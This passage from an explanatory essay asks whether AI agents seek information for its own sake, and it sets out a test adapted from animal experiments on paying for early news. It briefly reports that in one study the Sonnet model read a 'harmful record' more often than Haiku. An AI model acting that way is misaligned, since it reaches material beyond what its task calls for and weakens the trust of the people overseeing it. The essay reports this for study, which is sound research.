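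The evidence so far doesn't settle which side is right. You and colleagues trained three models to take costs into account, and the points they lost through bad decisions fell by 59% to 87% on new questions. Training made this correction faster than evolution could. But the models also treated mathematically equivalent offers differently more often than before. One of them got worse when the researchers raised the costs beyond those in its training. It seems to have learned rules for familiar costs rather than what information is worth.

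Larger models don't necessarily have better judgement either. Sonnet is larger than Haiku but read the harmful record twice as often. Zhang suggests this may be because Sonnet wrote less before acting, and warns against drawing conclusions about size from so few models.

Designers might also restore the drive deliberately. Amayuelas and colleagues want agents for open-ended research to choose their own questions, as scientists do. Nobody can calculate the value of such a question in advance, so a general reward for learning may be the best available guide, as it may have been for animals for the same reason.

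### A test modelled on the animal experiments

A fair test could use most of the design of the coin and juice task. On each trial, the agent chooses between two offers, each listing four equally likely point amounts. The agent knows that a program has already drawn the result. The name of each offer, "amber" or "teal", shows whether an early message will reveal the result or contain only a meaningless code of the same length. The agent then copies out a few lines of text, which creates a delay between the early message and the result, and sees the result whichever offer it chose.

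The experimenters would vary several things:

- On some trials both offers pay the same on average, and on others the informative one pays 2%, 5%, 10% or 20% less.
- Halfway through, "amber" and "teal" swap meanings, and the agent is free to notice this from a new set of instructions.
- The four amounts are 6, 6, 6, 6 on some trials, 2, 6, 6, 10 on others, and 2, 2, 10, 10 on the rest, so the average stays the same while the uncertainty changes.

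An agent might also accept a lower payoff out of carelessness. On some trials, the lower-paying offer should therefore also come with a meaningless code instead of early news. If the agent accepts a 5% loss on 40% of trials when it gets early news and on 12% when it gets a code, only the difference of 28 percentage points can be due to the news.

The agent also has to understand the task. It should be able to state each offer's average reward and explain that the early message can't change the outcome. On some trials the instructions should state both averages, since this greatly improved the choices of the models that You and colleagues tested.

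Other trials should make the message useful, to test whether the agent can tell useful messages from useless ones. Suppose it holds the offer of 2, 2, 10, 10 and can exchange it for a sure 6 after reading the message. It will keep a 10 and exchange a 2, for an average of 8 points instead of 6, so the message is worth 2 points. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses a program to calculate in this way how much each missing fact can change the best decision, so nobody has to judge afterwards whether a question was worth asking. An agent that seeks information only for its use should be willing to give up as many as 2 points for the message here and none on the ordinary trials.

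| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Pays for useful news only | No sign of a motive to know for its own sake |
| Picks useless news when it is free, but never pays for it | A habit of looking, or a way of breaking ties |
| Pays as often for a meaningless code | Carelessness about costs |
| Stays with the same word after the swap | A liking for the word |
| Stops paying once it sees both averages | A failure to work out that the news is useless |
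| Still pays when it sees both averages, follows the news after the swap, and pays more when the amounts vary more | The same pattern as in monkeys and people |

The last result would be the best evidence of a motive, but a model could also produce it by imitation. Its training data probably includes descriptions of people who can't bear to wait for news, and perhaps of these experiments. The experimenters could repeat the test with instructions that describe the agent first as an anxious lottery player and then as an accounting program. If the model pays only when described as the lottery player, it is probably imitating that character. The experimenters should also reword the task several times, because wording changed the models' choices in both Zhang's experiments and those by You and colleagues.

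Testing the same model at different stages of training would help show where the behaviour came from. If a model already gives up reward for useless information when it has only learned to predict text, the habit probably comes from human writing. If it starts to do so during post-training, the engineers could train two copies from the same starting point on the same tasks, one with a realistic penalty for each search and one with no penalty. If only the copy trained without the penalty gives up reward for useless information, it would have acquired the habit because its searches were never penalised. If the designers also used a curiosity reward, a third copy trained without it would show how much that reward contributed.
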